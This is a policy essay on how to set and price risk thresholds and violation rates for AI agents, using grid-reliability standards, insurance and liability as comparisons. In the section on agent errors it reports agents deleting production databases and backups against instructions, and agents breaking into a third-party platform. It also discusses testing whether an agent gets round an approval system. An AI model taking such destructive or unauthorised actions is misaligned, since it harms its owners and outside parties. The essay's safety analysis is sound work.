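| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
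| The limits of model tests are a problem for capability thresholds | 1.21 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban | 0.00 |

The experts broadly supported using risk thresholds as a guide, but on average were neutral about using them as a strict rule. Many of them probably had no strong view on the strict rule, rather than being split between support and opposition, because the statement about it was not among the five on which answers varied most.

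They were almost equally worried about the methods behind both kinds of threshold. This weakens the argument that capability thresholds are the dependable alternative. Testers can measure abilities more easily than risks, but they may still miss some of a model's abilities.

Respondents from the private sector were much less keen on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, giving the idea an average rating of −0.08, compared with 0.70 from everyone else. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the exact gap is uncertain. Their low rating is still notable because they were the respondents closest to the companies, which the method would require to justify their thresholds in terms of harm.

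The survey is weak evidence that thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and that their questions may have suggested they are. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper that proposed using risk thresholds as a guide.

### Does an unstated number do anything?

Supporters of risk thresholds reply to those who would rather avoid numbers that developers accept some risk with every release, whether or not they state it. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone will acquire a biological weapon with the model's help.

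The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the unstated number influences anyone's behaviour. Suppose managers discuss the account agent and approve it without estimating its violation rate, which is in fact 1 in 50,000. They might also have approved it at 1 in 5,000, or rejected it at 1 in 50,000 if they had known the rate. Another team in the same company could accept a rate a hundred times higher without anyone noticing, and nobody can enforce a limit that is only inferred from past decisions.

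Spending decisions can sometimes reveal the cost that managers implicitly assign to a violation. If managers refuse to pay $100,000 a year for a check they expect to prevent five violations a year, they are acting as if each violation costs less than $20,000. If they pay the same amount elsewhere to prevent one similar violation, they are being inconsistent. But this comparison requires an estimate of how many violations each check prevents, which a company without numbers may not have.

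The reply therefore supports writing a number down more than it supports the claim that companies already follow one. With a stated number, two teams can compare their decisions and outsiders can challenge the number, even if exceeding it triggers only a further review.

Capability tests contain numbers as well. Suppose the account agent passes only if it never gets round the approval system in 100 attempts. An agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average has a 37% chance of passing, and one that succeeds once in 1,000 has a 90% chance. By choosing 100 attempts, the company has effectively decided how much ability it will tolerate. This number is binding, unlike the managers' unstated violation rate, because a single success fails the agent.

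A capability test also doesn't measure how often an agent will misuse an ability in normal work. Of two agents with permission to delete records, one might delete the wrong record once in 1,000 deletions and the other once in a million. Both have the same ability, so only a violation rate can distinguish them.

### Building the missing estimates

Researchers have started to build the risk models that numerical thresholds depend on, mostly for hacking, where there is more data than for other severe AI risks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of connected events or conditions with probabilities that describe how each one affects the next.

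Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money, is a simple example. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in automated, AI-written emails, compared with 12% for traditional ones. If half of the phishing emails that reach a company's staff were AI-written, the overall click rate would be 33%. If the AI-written share rose to 90%, the click rate would rise to about 50%.

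The network can also estimate the probability of a cause from its effect. If half of the emails are AI-written and an employee clicks on a link in one of them, there is an 82% chance that AI wrote that email. A fuller network would include email filters, staff training and the attackers' skill, and researchers could update it as new evidence arrived.

Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks and did not estimate the overall risk. They found plenty of relevant information but no standard method for turning a model's test results into probabilities. Vendors can exaggerate threats in industry reports to sell security products, and experts often disagree. Errors can also compound when probabilities are multiplied. If each of five estimates is twice the true value, their product will be 32 times too high.

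*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, is a more developed attempt. They first estimated the risk of attacks without AI, then used AI models' scores on hacking tests to estimate how each part of the risk would change. Both people and language models supplied estimates. Jackson and colleagues caution that risk models of this kind often treat each step as a complete success or failure, which leaves out partial successes.

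The results include the percentage increase in expected harm. To compare that increase with a risk threshold, a company would also need to know the original level of harm. As Koessler and colleagues point out, the same percentage increase means far more extra deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. Even a reliable estimate would not determine how much risk people ought to accept.

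### Numbers in company frameworks

Jackson and colleagues also compared the hacking thresholds that AI companies had published by January 2026. Most used undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and many did not make clear whether the model's user was a beginner or an expert. The table lists the main numbers they found.

| Company | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | At least a tenfold reduction | An expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure |
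| Meta | One month or more | The average time human experts would need to find the flaws that the model can find and exploit |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | The size of a catastrophe |
| OpenAI, 2023 version only | More than a twofold increase | The productivity of people carrying out hacking tasks |

None of these numbers is a maximum probability of harm. Magic's and Meta's numbers make their capability thresholds more precise, while xAI's figures define how severe a catastrophe is but don't limit its probability. xAI's 2025 limits on dishonest answers and answers to restricted queries do cap failure rates, but only for a model's answers in tests.

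Companies revise these documents often, so the comparison may already be out of date. Anthropic has since changed its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI had already removed its twofold limit from a later version of its framework, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why. Publishing a number does little to bind a company if it can drop the number without explanation.

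## Whether a number set by convention is arbitrary

Critics who call one day in ten years arbitrary may mean that nobody derived it, that planners apply it inconsistently, or that a proper derivation would give a different number. These complaints need different evidence, because showing that nobody derived the number doesn't show that it is far off, and deriving it carefully wouldn't ensure that everyone who uses it interprets it the same way.

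### No derivation

Nobody derived the number. Watchorn, whose figure became the standard, gave no calculation for it. Munasinghe and Gellerson (1979), in *Economic Criteria for Optimizing Power System Reliability Levels*, observed that the industry had set its reliability standards by rule of thumb, and proposed a simulation to compare the costs and benefits of each level of reliability. More than thirty years later, utilities and regulators still typically enforced the standard without evaluating its economic effects, according to Pfeifenberger, Spees and colleagues (2013), in *Resource Adequacy Requirements*. They worked for the consultancies Brattle and Astrape and wrote the study for the US energy regulator, FERC.

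A number chosen casually may still be right, but it is hard to update. Britain's standard of three hours a year came from a cost of capacity and a value of lost load, so anyone who thinks lost load is now worth twice as much can halve the hours. The standard of one day in ten years had no such inputs, so if capacity becomes cheaper or customers come to depend more on electricity, nobody can tell from the original reasoning how far the number should move. A company that picks a violation rate by judgement can avoid this problem by writing down what it thought violations and safeguards would cost, even if both figures were guesses.

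### One phrase, several targets

The complaint about inconsistency is also true, and it has larger practical effects. Most American grid operators interpret "one day in ten years" as one shortage event in ten years, or 0.1 events a year. Others mistakenly interpret it as 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, which treats a count of days as a length of time. If a typical shortage lasts three hours, 0.1 events a year comes to 0.3 hours a year, an eighth of what the second interpretation allows. The two would agree only if shortages lasted a full day on average.

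*Resource Adequacy Requirements* measured how much the reading matters by simulating an invented but realistic region with a peak demand of 50,000 megawatts and connections to three neighbours. For each level of reserves, it simulated a year 9,600 times, once for each combination of 32 years of weather, six possible errors in forecasting economic growth and 50 patterns of plant breakdowns. The table gives the reserve margin, the percentage by which capacity must exceed expected peak demand, under each reading.

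| Reading of "one day in ten years" | Required reserve margin |
|---|---|
| 2.4 hours of disconnections a year | 8.2% |
| One disconnection in ten years | 15.2% |
| One disconnection or voltage reduction in ten years | 16.2% |
| One depletion of operating reserves, or anything worse, in ten years | 19.2% |

*Operating reserves are the spare capacity an operator keeps ready from minute to minute.*

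The gap between 8.2% and 15.2% amounts to 3,500 megawatts of power stations. They would cost $420 million a year at the study's price of $120 per kilowatt a year.

Even when grid operators interpret the standard the same way, they may protect their customers differently. A 100 megawatt-hour shortage counts as one event on both a small grid and a grid ten times larger, although each customer of the small grid is ten times as likely to lose power.

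Accounting rules add a further difference of up to five percentage points. Suppose a grid has 100,000 megawatts each of demand and generation, and customers who will cut their use by 20,000 megawatts on request. Its margin is 20% if planners count that cut as supply and 25% if they subtract it from demand. New York reported a target of 16.1% and PJM one of 15.6%, but under PJM's rules for rating wind, solar and flexible demand, New York's would have been 10.7%. Unlike the different readings of the target, these accounting rules don't necessarily change how many plants anyone builds, but they make it very hard to compare different grids' published margins. Pfeifenberger suggests in The Brattle Group's press release about the study, *Report by Brattle Economists Reveals Significant Variations in Resource Adequacy Requirements*, that the industry accepted this range of standards "perhaps without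 a clear realization that these differences exist".

A short guide from WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, shows how the misreading happens. *ODITY Threshold Interpretations* (2022) converts one day in ten years into 24 hours in ten years, and then into 2.4 hours a year. It then converts this into an hourly threshold, given in one place as having enough power 99.8% of the time and in another as a risk of no more than 0.02%. The two don't match, because a risk of 0.2% in every hour adds up to 17.5 hours of shortage a year, and a risk of 0.02% to 1.75 hours. The 99.8% is presumably a slip for 99.98%. Exactly 2.4 hours a year would be about 0.027%.

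The two readings appeared in a 2026 legal dispute over a coal plant in Washington State. A federal emergency order covering the plant relied partly on an assessment by NERC that the region faced elevated risk, a label NERC applies when, for example, it expects more than 0.1 hours of shortage over the summer. In the *Third Declaration of Callahan Moriyasu*, Moriyasu, an analyst in the state attorney general's office, called that threshold arbitrary and contrasted it with the industry's benchmark of 0.1 events or 2.4 hours a year. The strength of the objection depends on which benchmark is used. NERC's threshold is 24 times stricter than 2.4 hours a year, but only about three times stricter than 0.1 events a year if each event lasts three hours.

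### The value a target implies

Whether the number matches a proper derivation is harder to test. One way is to run the cost rule backwards. If the cheapest number of shortage hours is CONE / VOLL, then a planner who insists on a particular number of hours is acting as though

VOLL = CONE / LOLE

with LOLE in hours. This is the target's implied value, the cost per failure that would have to be true for the target to be the cheapest choice.

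Suppose capacity costs $100 per kilowatt a year, or $100,000 per megawatt, and each shortage lasts three hours. A standard of one event in ten years allows 0.3 hours of shortage a year, which implies that avoiding a megawatt-hour of shortage is worth about $333,000. If the same standard is read as 2.4 hours a year, the implied value is about $42,000.

Published figures for Texas can replace these round numbers. Pfeifenberger, Newell and Spees (2014), in *Energy and Capacity Markets*, report that one event in ten years came to 0.23 hours of shortage a year in their model of the state's grid. Potomac Economics, which monitors the Texas market for the state's regulator, puts the yearly cost of a new gas turbine there at about $105,000 per megawatt in its *2024 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2025). Dividing that cost by the yearly hours of shortage gives an implied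 value of about $457,000 per megawatt-hour for one event in ten years, and $44,000 for 2.4 hours a year.

The Texas customer survey put the value of lost load at about $35,000 per megawatt-hour. At that value, the formula gives three hours of shortage a year as the cheapest target. A target of one event in ten years then looks 13 times too strict, while 2.4 hours a year looks nearly right.

This comparison makes the stricter reading look worse than it is, because a new plant does more than prevent disconnections. In the simulated region from 2013, the reserve margin with the lowest total cost to the region and its neighbours was 7.9%, which leaves slightly more than 2.4 hours of disconnections a year. From that margin, the formula would give a value of lost load of nearly $50,000 per megawatt-hour, but the value used in the model was $7,500. The additional plants recovered the rest of their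 cost in other ways, for example by replacing more expensive generators and by reducing how often customers had to be paid to cut their demand.

A fairer calculation counts only the part of a plant's cost that its owner cannot recover by selling electricity. In the Texas model, that part was $39,000 per megawatt a year when reserves were high enough for one event in ten years. Dividing by 0.23 hours gives about $170,000 per megawatt-hour, on top of the market price the plant already receives during a shortage. Other assumptions in the same study give values from about $130,000 to $260,000. Potomac Economics estimates that one event in ten years implies a value of more than $200,000, which is within that range.

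| Reading and method | Implied value per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| One event in ten years, full cost of a plant | $457,000 |
| One event in ten years, unrecovered cost only | $170,000 |
| 2.4 hours a year, full cost of a plant | $44,000 |
| *Texas survey, one-hour outage* | *$35,000* |

One event in ten years therefore still implies about five times the survey value. The gap would be wider if the comparison accounted for the length of shortages, because they lasted 2.3 hours on average in the Texas model and customers in the survey put a lower hourly cost on longer outages.

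The same correction makes 2.4 hours a year look too loose. The value it implies would fall below $44,000, perhaps well below the $35,000 that customers reported. The 2.4-hour standard also looks too loose in the simulated region, where it required a margin of only 8.2%, while the cheapest margin for the region's own customers was 10.3%. Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger (2011), in *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*, warn that a physical standard alone can produce reserves that are too low or too high, depending on the grid. For Texas, the best target probably lies between the two readings.

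### Fifty years of criticism

Economists have mostly argued against the stricter reading. Telson (1973), in *The economics of reliability for electric generation systems*, concluded from representative data that American utilities probably kept too much spare capacity. Telson (1975), in *The Economies of Alternative Levels of Reliability for Electric Power Generation Systems*, suggested relaxing the target to at least five days in ten years. Wilson (2010), in *Reconsidering Resource Adequacy, Part 1* in Public Utilities Fortnightly, wrote that the standard was perhaps ten times stricter than the benefits of extra capacity could justify, and that planners were even more cautious in practice. Wilson thought the standard made more sense for planners and regulators, who have to answer for any shortage, than for the consumers who pay for the capacity.

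Studies of particular grids support the same conclusion. A 1992 analysis for Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, found that the traditional target required a reserve margin of 22.5%, compared with 16.2% if planners balanced costs against benefits. In the Texas model, the cheapest margin was 10.2%, while limiting shortages to one event in ten years required 14.1%. Without intervention, the market would have produced a margin of 11.5%, with a shortage about every three years. The critics' estimates of the excess thus range from about threefold to tenfold. Several of the modern studies share authors and a simulation program, so they are not fully independent, but Telson reached a similar answer long before those studies or the program existed.

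Potomac Economics also makes the practical objection that investors in Texas will not build enough plants to meet a target that implies lost load is worth more than $200,000 per megawatt-hour. Texas has no separate payments for capacity, so the incentive to build has to come from high prices during shortages, and those prices imply a value of about $47,000. Most other American markets close this gap by paying plant owners for capacity as well as electricity.

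The Texas regulator has since added limits on the length and size of shortages to the limit of one event in ten years. If one of these additional limits became the binding one, Potomac Economics calculates, the implied value could exceed $1 million. At $105,000 per megawatt, that would be the cheapest choice only if customers should go without power for about six minutes a year. The firm was most concerned about the limit on size, because small changes in the model's assumptions can sharply alter the largest expected shortfall. It recommended a single limit on expected unserved energy, which takes account of both length and size. (The regulator kept all three limits but loosened the two new ones.)

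### How much a wrong number costs

A target can lead to far more or far fewer shortages than the best one and still cost almost the same. In Texas, raising the margin from 11.5% to 14.1% cut shortages by two-thirds and increased customers' bills by about 1%. In the simulated region, raising it from 7.9% to 15.2% increased customers' costs by 1.5%. Telson also put the possible savings at only a few percent of total system costs. The plants in dispute account for a small part of customers' bills, so Watchorn could miss the best number of shortages by a factor of five without making electricity much more expensive.

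The stricter target also protects against bad years. For the simulated region's own customers, a margin of 15.2% cost about $90 million a year more on average than the cheapest margin, 10.3%, but saved at least $630 million in the worst year out of twenty. According to the study, a highly risk-averse regulator might accept this trade, but a mildly risk-averse one probably would not.

This is a reasonable defence of the number, but 1% of Texan bills was about $400 million a year. Defenders therefore also point to the cost of changing the standard. ESIG notes that it influences billions of dollars of investment. Owners who built plants to meet the old target could lose income under a looser one, and lenders might charge more for the next plant if they expected the rules to change again.

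Those costs arise mainly once, though, while the cost of a poor target recurs every year. At a discount rate of 5%, saving $400 million every year forever is worth $8 billion today. The true saving would be smaller, because loosening a target does not recover money already spent on plants. It saves money only when demand grows or old plants close and the grid would otherwise need new ones. Pfeifenberger and colleagues argue for settling such questions while reserves are plentiful, so that investors know the rules before they commit money.

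### The same test for an agent

For the account agent, the cheapest violation rate was the one at which expected losses equal *a*, the yearly price of a proportional improvement in safety. The loss per violation that a target implies is therefore *a* divided by the number of violations the target allows in a year. With *a* at $200,000, the implied losses are as follows.

| Target | Violations allowed a year | Implied loss per violation |
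|---|---|---|
| Bajaj's limit for credit and medical decisions, critical failures only | 333 | $600 |
| 1 in 100,000 actions | 10 | $20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 actions | 1 | $200,000 |
| One violation in ten years | 0.1 | $2 million |

One violation in ten years makes sense on cost grounds only if a violation costs $2 million on average, a hundred times the $20,000 assumed earlier. Bajaj's limit is too lenient, because it implies that a critical error in medical triage costs $600, and few people would put it that low. The value of *a* is an assumption, but it would have to be more than 30 times higher to bring Bajaj's implied loss up to $20,000.

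The agent's target can be misread as easily as the grid's. Suppose violations come in bursts of 100. If the company counts each burst as one incident, a target of one incident in ten years allows an average of ten violations a year. The implied loss is still $2 million per incident, but that is $20,000 per violation, the figure assumed earlier. The same policy wording could therefore describe the cheapest target or, if each violation counts as an incident, one that is a hundred times too strict.

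Safeguards can also have other benefits, just as power stations do. A reviewer who looks for forbidden payments will also catch typing errors. If those catches were worth three-quarters of what the safeguards cost, the company should count only $50,000 of *a* as the cost of preventing violations, and one violation in ten years would imply a figure of $500,000 rather than $2 million.

The defence that a wrong number costs little may or may not apply to AI agents, depending on how much the agent's work is worth. Holding the agent to one violation in ten years cost $723,000 a year more than the cheapest choice, a 64% increase in the combined cost of safeguards and violations. That extra cost is a tolerable 1.4% of the value of the agent's work if it does $50 million worth a year, but it would use up most of the benefit of an agent that does $1 million worth. Changing the number should at least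 be cheaper than it is for a grid, because a company can revise an approval rule in days, while a grid operator may still be paying for power stations built thirty years ago.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

People who disagree about a particular target can make much progress by comparing two ranges. One is the value the target implies for preventing a failure, calculated with high and low estimates of what protection costs. The other is the measured cost of a failure, with its margin of error. Before making the comparison, they must define a failure precisely enough that two analysts with the same records would count the same number of failures.

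If the ranges overlap, the target is defensible on cost grounds, whoever chose it and for whatever reason. If they don't, its defenders have to identify a harm that the measurements omit and roughly estimate its size. In Texas, a target of one event in ten years implies a cost of at least $130,000 per megawatt-hour, while the upper end of the survey's margin of error is about $53,000. To defend the target on cost grounds, they therefore need to find at least $77,000 of further harm per megawatt-hour, perhaps in lost public confidence or in disasters that the model omits.

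For agents, the cost of protection can be measured at least roughly, but nobody has a comparable range for the cost of a violation. To defend a limit of one violation in ten years, a company would need evidence that violations cost about $2 million on average. Not all of them would have to be expensive. If 99 in every 100 cost $2,000, the remaining one would have to cost about $200 million.

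## Whether the harm an agent does can be priced

Electricity planners can estimate what an outage costs per megawatt-hour, but no equivalent figure exists for the harm agents do. Their violations have no common unit, some cannot be undone, many hurt people outside the company, and a few cause harms that have no market price.

### What agent errors have cost so far

Press reports of agent errors describe the damage but rarely estimate it in money. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a database holding records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms depend on. The outage lasted 30 hours (OECD, 2026). The agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless asked (Chandler, 2026), so the deletion violated a constraint.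 Another agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's next season (Landymore, 2026).

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker, but a count does not give an average loss. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that they know of hardly any public incident database that records exact dollar costs.

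Most of the public amounts come from legal disputes, and many concern systems that only produce text. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer after the airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In a much larger claim, the solar installer Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in AI-written search summaries, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. A court may award much less.

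### Losses without a common unit

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to price agent errors. To give a sense of scale, it lists 31 public events, with losses from $812 in the Air Canada case to $2.3 billion for a cyberattack on the payments company Change Healthcare. Most were hacks or ordinary software failures, and none was an insurance claim for an agent.

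The largest of these losses is millions of times the smallest. In the Texas survey of outage costs, the highest figure per megawatt-hour was only about 600 times the lowest. The comparison is a little unfair, because the total cost of a power cut also varies enormously with its size. But planners can divide that total by the electricity lost, and there is no equivalent unit for the harm an agent does. Counting deleted records would work poorly, since a thousand test records may be worth nothing and one contract may be worth millions.

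Xu and colleagues therefore price each task separately, based on what the agent does and whose systems it acts on. They assume the following typical customers.

| Customer's use of the agent | Average value of assets exposed | Cost of one human check |
|---|---|---|
| Looking things up | $2,000 | $20 |
| Customer support | $12,000 | $45 |
| Writing software | $35,000 | $80 |
| Financial operations | $250,000 | $220 |

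One of their examples is an agent that repairs a date format and then updates a company's live database. Only two of its ten actions change anything, and the database update carries nearly all the risk because the agent did no trial run. The method estimates a 22.1% chance of failure with $29,200 at stake, so the expected loss is $6,453. The insurance premium is $12,324, which is the expected loss plus 5%, plus 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, plus $50 for administration.

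Few companies would accept that expected loss on one update when a check costing $80 would pay for itself by preventing little more than 1% of it. Even if the true expected loss were a tenth as large, the check would need to prevent only an eighth of it to cover its cost. A rough price can therefore be good enough to decide which actions a person should review, even when it is too rough to set an insurance premium.

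Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real records of coding agents' work. A policy of intervening only where the expected saving exceeded the cost led to interventions in 19% of tasks and reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks by 72%. But the losses came from the researchers' own rules. Expert reviewers left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, yet rated the reasoning behind the loss fully sound in only 54% of cases and partly sound in the rest. The experiment therefore supports the method of choosing what to review much more than the dollar figures.

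### Damage that cannot be undone

The cost of a reversible violation is roughly the cost of reversing it. Xu and colleagues score each action's irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 0.7 for a deletion that someone can restore, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. They multiply the rest of the risk score by this number, so an action that changes nothing has a risk score of zero. In their simulations, removing irreversibility worsened the ranking of risky tasks far more than removing any other factor. But they built the simulated data themselves, so this is weak evidence about real losses.

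Suppose restoring a wrongly deleted database costs $500 if a backup works and $2 million if it doesn't. If backups fail once in 1,000 attempts, the average loss is about $2,500. If they fail once in 100, it is about $20,500. The loss per violation depends mainly on how often backups fail, which a company can test without knowing anything about the agent.

That calculation fails if the agent can also delete the backups, as happened at PocketOS. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the head of the hosting company helped restore data within an hour of getting involved. With a less helpful host, the same deletion might have cost far more. Keeping one copy where the agent can't delete it removes much of that uncertainty.

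An average loss also leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose deleting an old archive saves $1,000, but there is a 1% chance that the company will later need it and lose $80,000 without it. The expected gain from deleting it now is $200. If waiting a month costs $50 and would reveal whether anyone needs the archive, the expected gain from waiting is $940. Economists call this difference an option value, and it is a reason to make agents delay irreversible actions even when the expected gain from acting now is positive.

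### When other people bear the loss

A company that knows the full cost of a violation may still choose too high a violation rate if other people pay most of that cost. For the account agent, the cheapest rate was 1 in 100,000, with an average loss of $20,000 per violation. If the company pays only a tenth of that loss, or $2,000, its own cheapest rate is 200,000 / (1,000,000 × 2,000), or 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the rate that is cheapest for everyone combined.

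| Yearly cost | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | $921,000 | $461,000 |
| Company's share of losses | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| **Company's total** | **$941,000** | **$661,000** |
| Other people's losses | $180,000 | $1,800,000 |
| **Everyone's total** | **$1,121,000** | **$2,461,000** |

The company saves $280,000 a year by choosing the laxer rate, and other people lose an extra $1.62 million. Better data on losses would not change the company's choice, because it has already counted its own costs correctly.

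Liability can close the gap by making the company pay for the harm it causes. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, so their actions are attributable to their owners. But AI providers often disclaim responsibility for consequential losses in their contracts, as Xu and colleagues note, and victims may never learn which agent harmed them. If only a quarter of violations led to a successful claim, damages would have to be four times the $18,000 harm, or $72,000, to give the company the right incentive.

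Fines can make up such a shortfall. They also suit harms spread so thinly that nobody would sue, although the regulator then has to estimate the loss. If a company is liable only when it has been careless, a court must decide what violation rate a careful company would have achieved. Under strict liability the company pays either way, so the court needs to establish only the harm and its cause. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report on American law, recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses.

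None of this works fully on a company that cannot pay. In the earlier case, 99 violations in 100 cost $2,000 each and the other costs $1.8 million. If the company could pay at most $500,000 before going bankrupt, it would pay only about $7,000 per violation on average, even if it were strictly liable for all the harm. The violation rate that minimizes its costs would then be about 1 in 35,000, nearly three times as high as it should be. Larger fines would not help, because the company already loses everything it has in the severe cases.

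Compulsory insurance can fix this if the policy covers the whole $1.8 million and the premium rises with the violation rate. If every company paid the same premium, a company could let its agent's violation rate rise without paying more. Insurers have rewarded safety in other fields. Trout and colleagues report discounts of 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted safer practices, and premiums that differed by up to about 40% between nuclear plants.

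### What insurers cover and what they charge

Trout and colleagues propose a premium formula that starts by multiplying the average loss per failure, the chance of failure per use and the amount of use. For the account agent at its cheapest rate, this gives $200,000 a year. The insurer then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many customers failing together, and adds a profit margin. If the design and industry adjustments change nothing, the risk of customers failing together adds 50% and the margin is 20% of the premium, the company pays $375,000 a year.

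At a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, the premium would be $3.75 million, so the company would willingly spend $461,000 on safeguards to avoid the increase. It would in fact spend too much on safeguards, because the premium comes to $37,500 per violation, which makes a rate of about 1 in 190,000 cheapest for the company. Counting only safeguards and actual losses, that rate costs just $32,000 a year more than the best rate.

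Insurers are still far from pricing the harm agents do. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026 was in policies that do not mention AI. Trout's firm insures agents, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and a way of selling new insurance. Even so, a company cannot lower its premium by making its agents safer if the premium does not take agents into account.

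Since January 2026, a standard form has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Berkley, a large insurer, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But those policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in. Damage an agent does with access its owner gave it may not count as one, and many constraint violations are of that kind. The law firm Fenwick warns that a company may find that none of its policies fully covers an AI loss.

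Some insurers sell separate AI policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Insurers can therefore put a price on some agent errors, but they have too few past claims to show that the price is accurate.

Shared models make large losses especially hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 companies that use the same model, and once a century a faulty update costs each of them $50,000. The expected cost is $50 million a year, but the insurer would owe $5 billion all at once. Adding more customers would increase that bill. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion, and suggest that AI developers insure one another, with government backing. CSIS's *The Insurance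 Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also proposes a federal backstop, modelled on the American law on nuclear accidents. A backstop would compensate victims, but if taxpayers fund it, developers still have too little reason to prevent the disaster.

### Deaths, privacy and institutions

Regulators usually price fatal risks with the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses this $13.7 million figure for analyses in 2024 prices.

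Suppose a hospital's agent handles prescriptions, one in 100 of its violations kills a patient, and its other costs match those of the account agent. Deaths add $137,000 to the average loss per violation, bringing it to $157,000, and the violation rate that minimizes total cost falls to about 1 in 785,000. At that rate, the hospital should expect one death every 78 years, and a thousand such hospitals should expect about 13 deaths a year in total.

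The main objection to using the value of a statistical life is that economists estimate it largely from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. Those workers agreed to the risk, at least in principle, and got something for it. A patient harmed by a hospital's agent may not have agreed to the risk or received anything in return. The amount people will accept also depends on their income, so a value based strictly on each person's choices would give poor people less protection. Agencies usually avoid this by using one average for everyone, which is as much a moral decision as an economic one.

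Privacy is harder to price because the available figures measure something else. Equifax, a credit agency, agreed to pay at least $575 million over a breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people, or roughly $4 per person. What Equifax paid is weak evidence of what the loss of privacy was worth to those people. Damage to institutions is even harder to price. In 2023, a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The fine does not measure the time judges would spend checking every reference if such citations became common.

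### Prices, consent and ceilings

Economists reply that spending decisions imply a price for a harm even when people refuse to set one. If a hospital rejects a safeguard that costs $100,000 a year and would prevent an average of one death every 20 years, it is acting as if preventing a death is worth less than $2 million. If it spends ten times as much on another safeguard with the same effect, it could save more lives by spending that money on several safeguards like the first.

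This argument is strong on how to spend a safety budget but weaker on which risks a company may impose on others. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be endangered for another's profit can accept the hospital's calculation and still object that the patients never agreed to the risk. Compensation after a death does not resolve that objection, because the person who had the right can no longer receive it.

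One answer is to require consent from the people an agent could harm. A bank could let customers choose whether a human or an agent handles their accounts, and charge a lower fee for the agent. Consent is much harder to get from third parties, such as Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. It also cannot be required for every risk, since nobody could drive a car if every pedestrian had to agree first.

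The other answer is to set a fixed ceiling on the risk to any one person, whatever it costs to meet. British nuclear regulators set such a limit and weigh costs against benefits only below it. For agents, the ceiling would have to cover the combined risk from all the agents a person is exposed to. If the total limit is 1 in a million a year and 200 agents could each endanger the same person, an equal share is 1 in 200 million a year per agent. Someone still has to justify the number chosen, but they can do so by appealing to what people are entitled to, without putting a price on a life.

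### Where a price is good enough

Pricing works best when the company can reverse the violation or fully compensate for it, the people harmed can identify the cause and claim compensation, and the violation resembles errors people already make. Wrong refunds, duplicate orders and short outages fit this description, as do many deletions if the agent cannot reach the backups. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers can often use the costs of similar human errors, because a leaked customer file does much the same damage whoever leaked it. Claims Journal links to a report that puts the average cost of a data breach at a record $5 million, although an average for breaches large enough to study would overstate the cost of a small leak.

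Price alone is a poor basis for accepting violations that could kill people, destroy something irreplaceable or cause losses too large for anyone to pay. A company can still use estimated costs to choose among safeguards against such violations once a ceiling on the risk or a ban on certain actions is in place.

Better records would move more violations into the first group. Each record should give the cost in dollars, who bore it, whether anyone could reverse the damage and how long that took. If a company has ten violations a year and one in 100 is severe, it would need about a century to record ten severe ones. Two hundred such companies sharing their records would need about six months. Anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling claims after premiums rose in the 1970s, and used them to develop safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s,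 though other improvements in medicine probably contributed.

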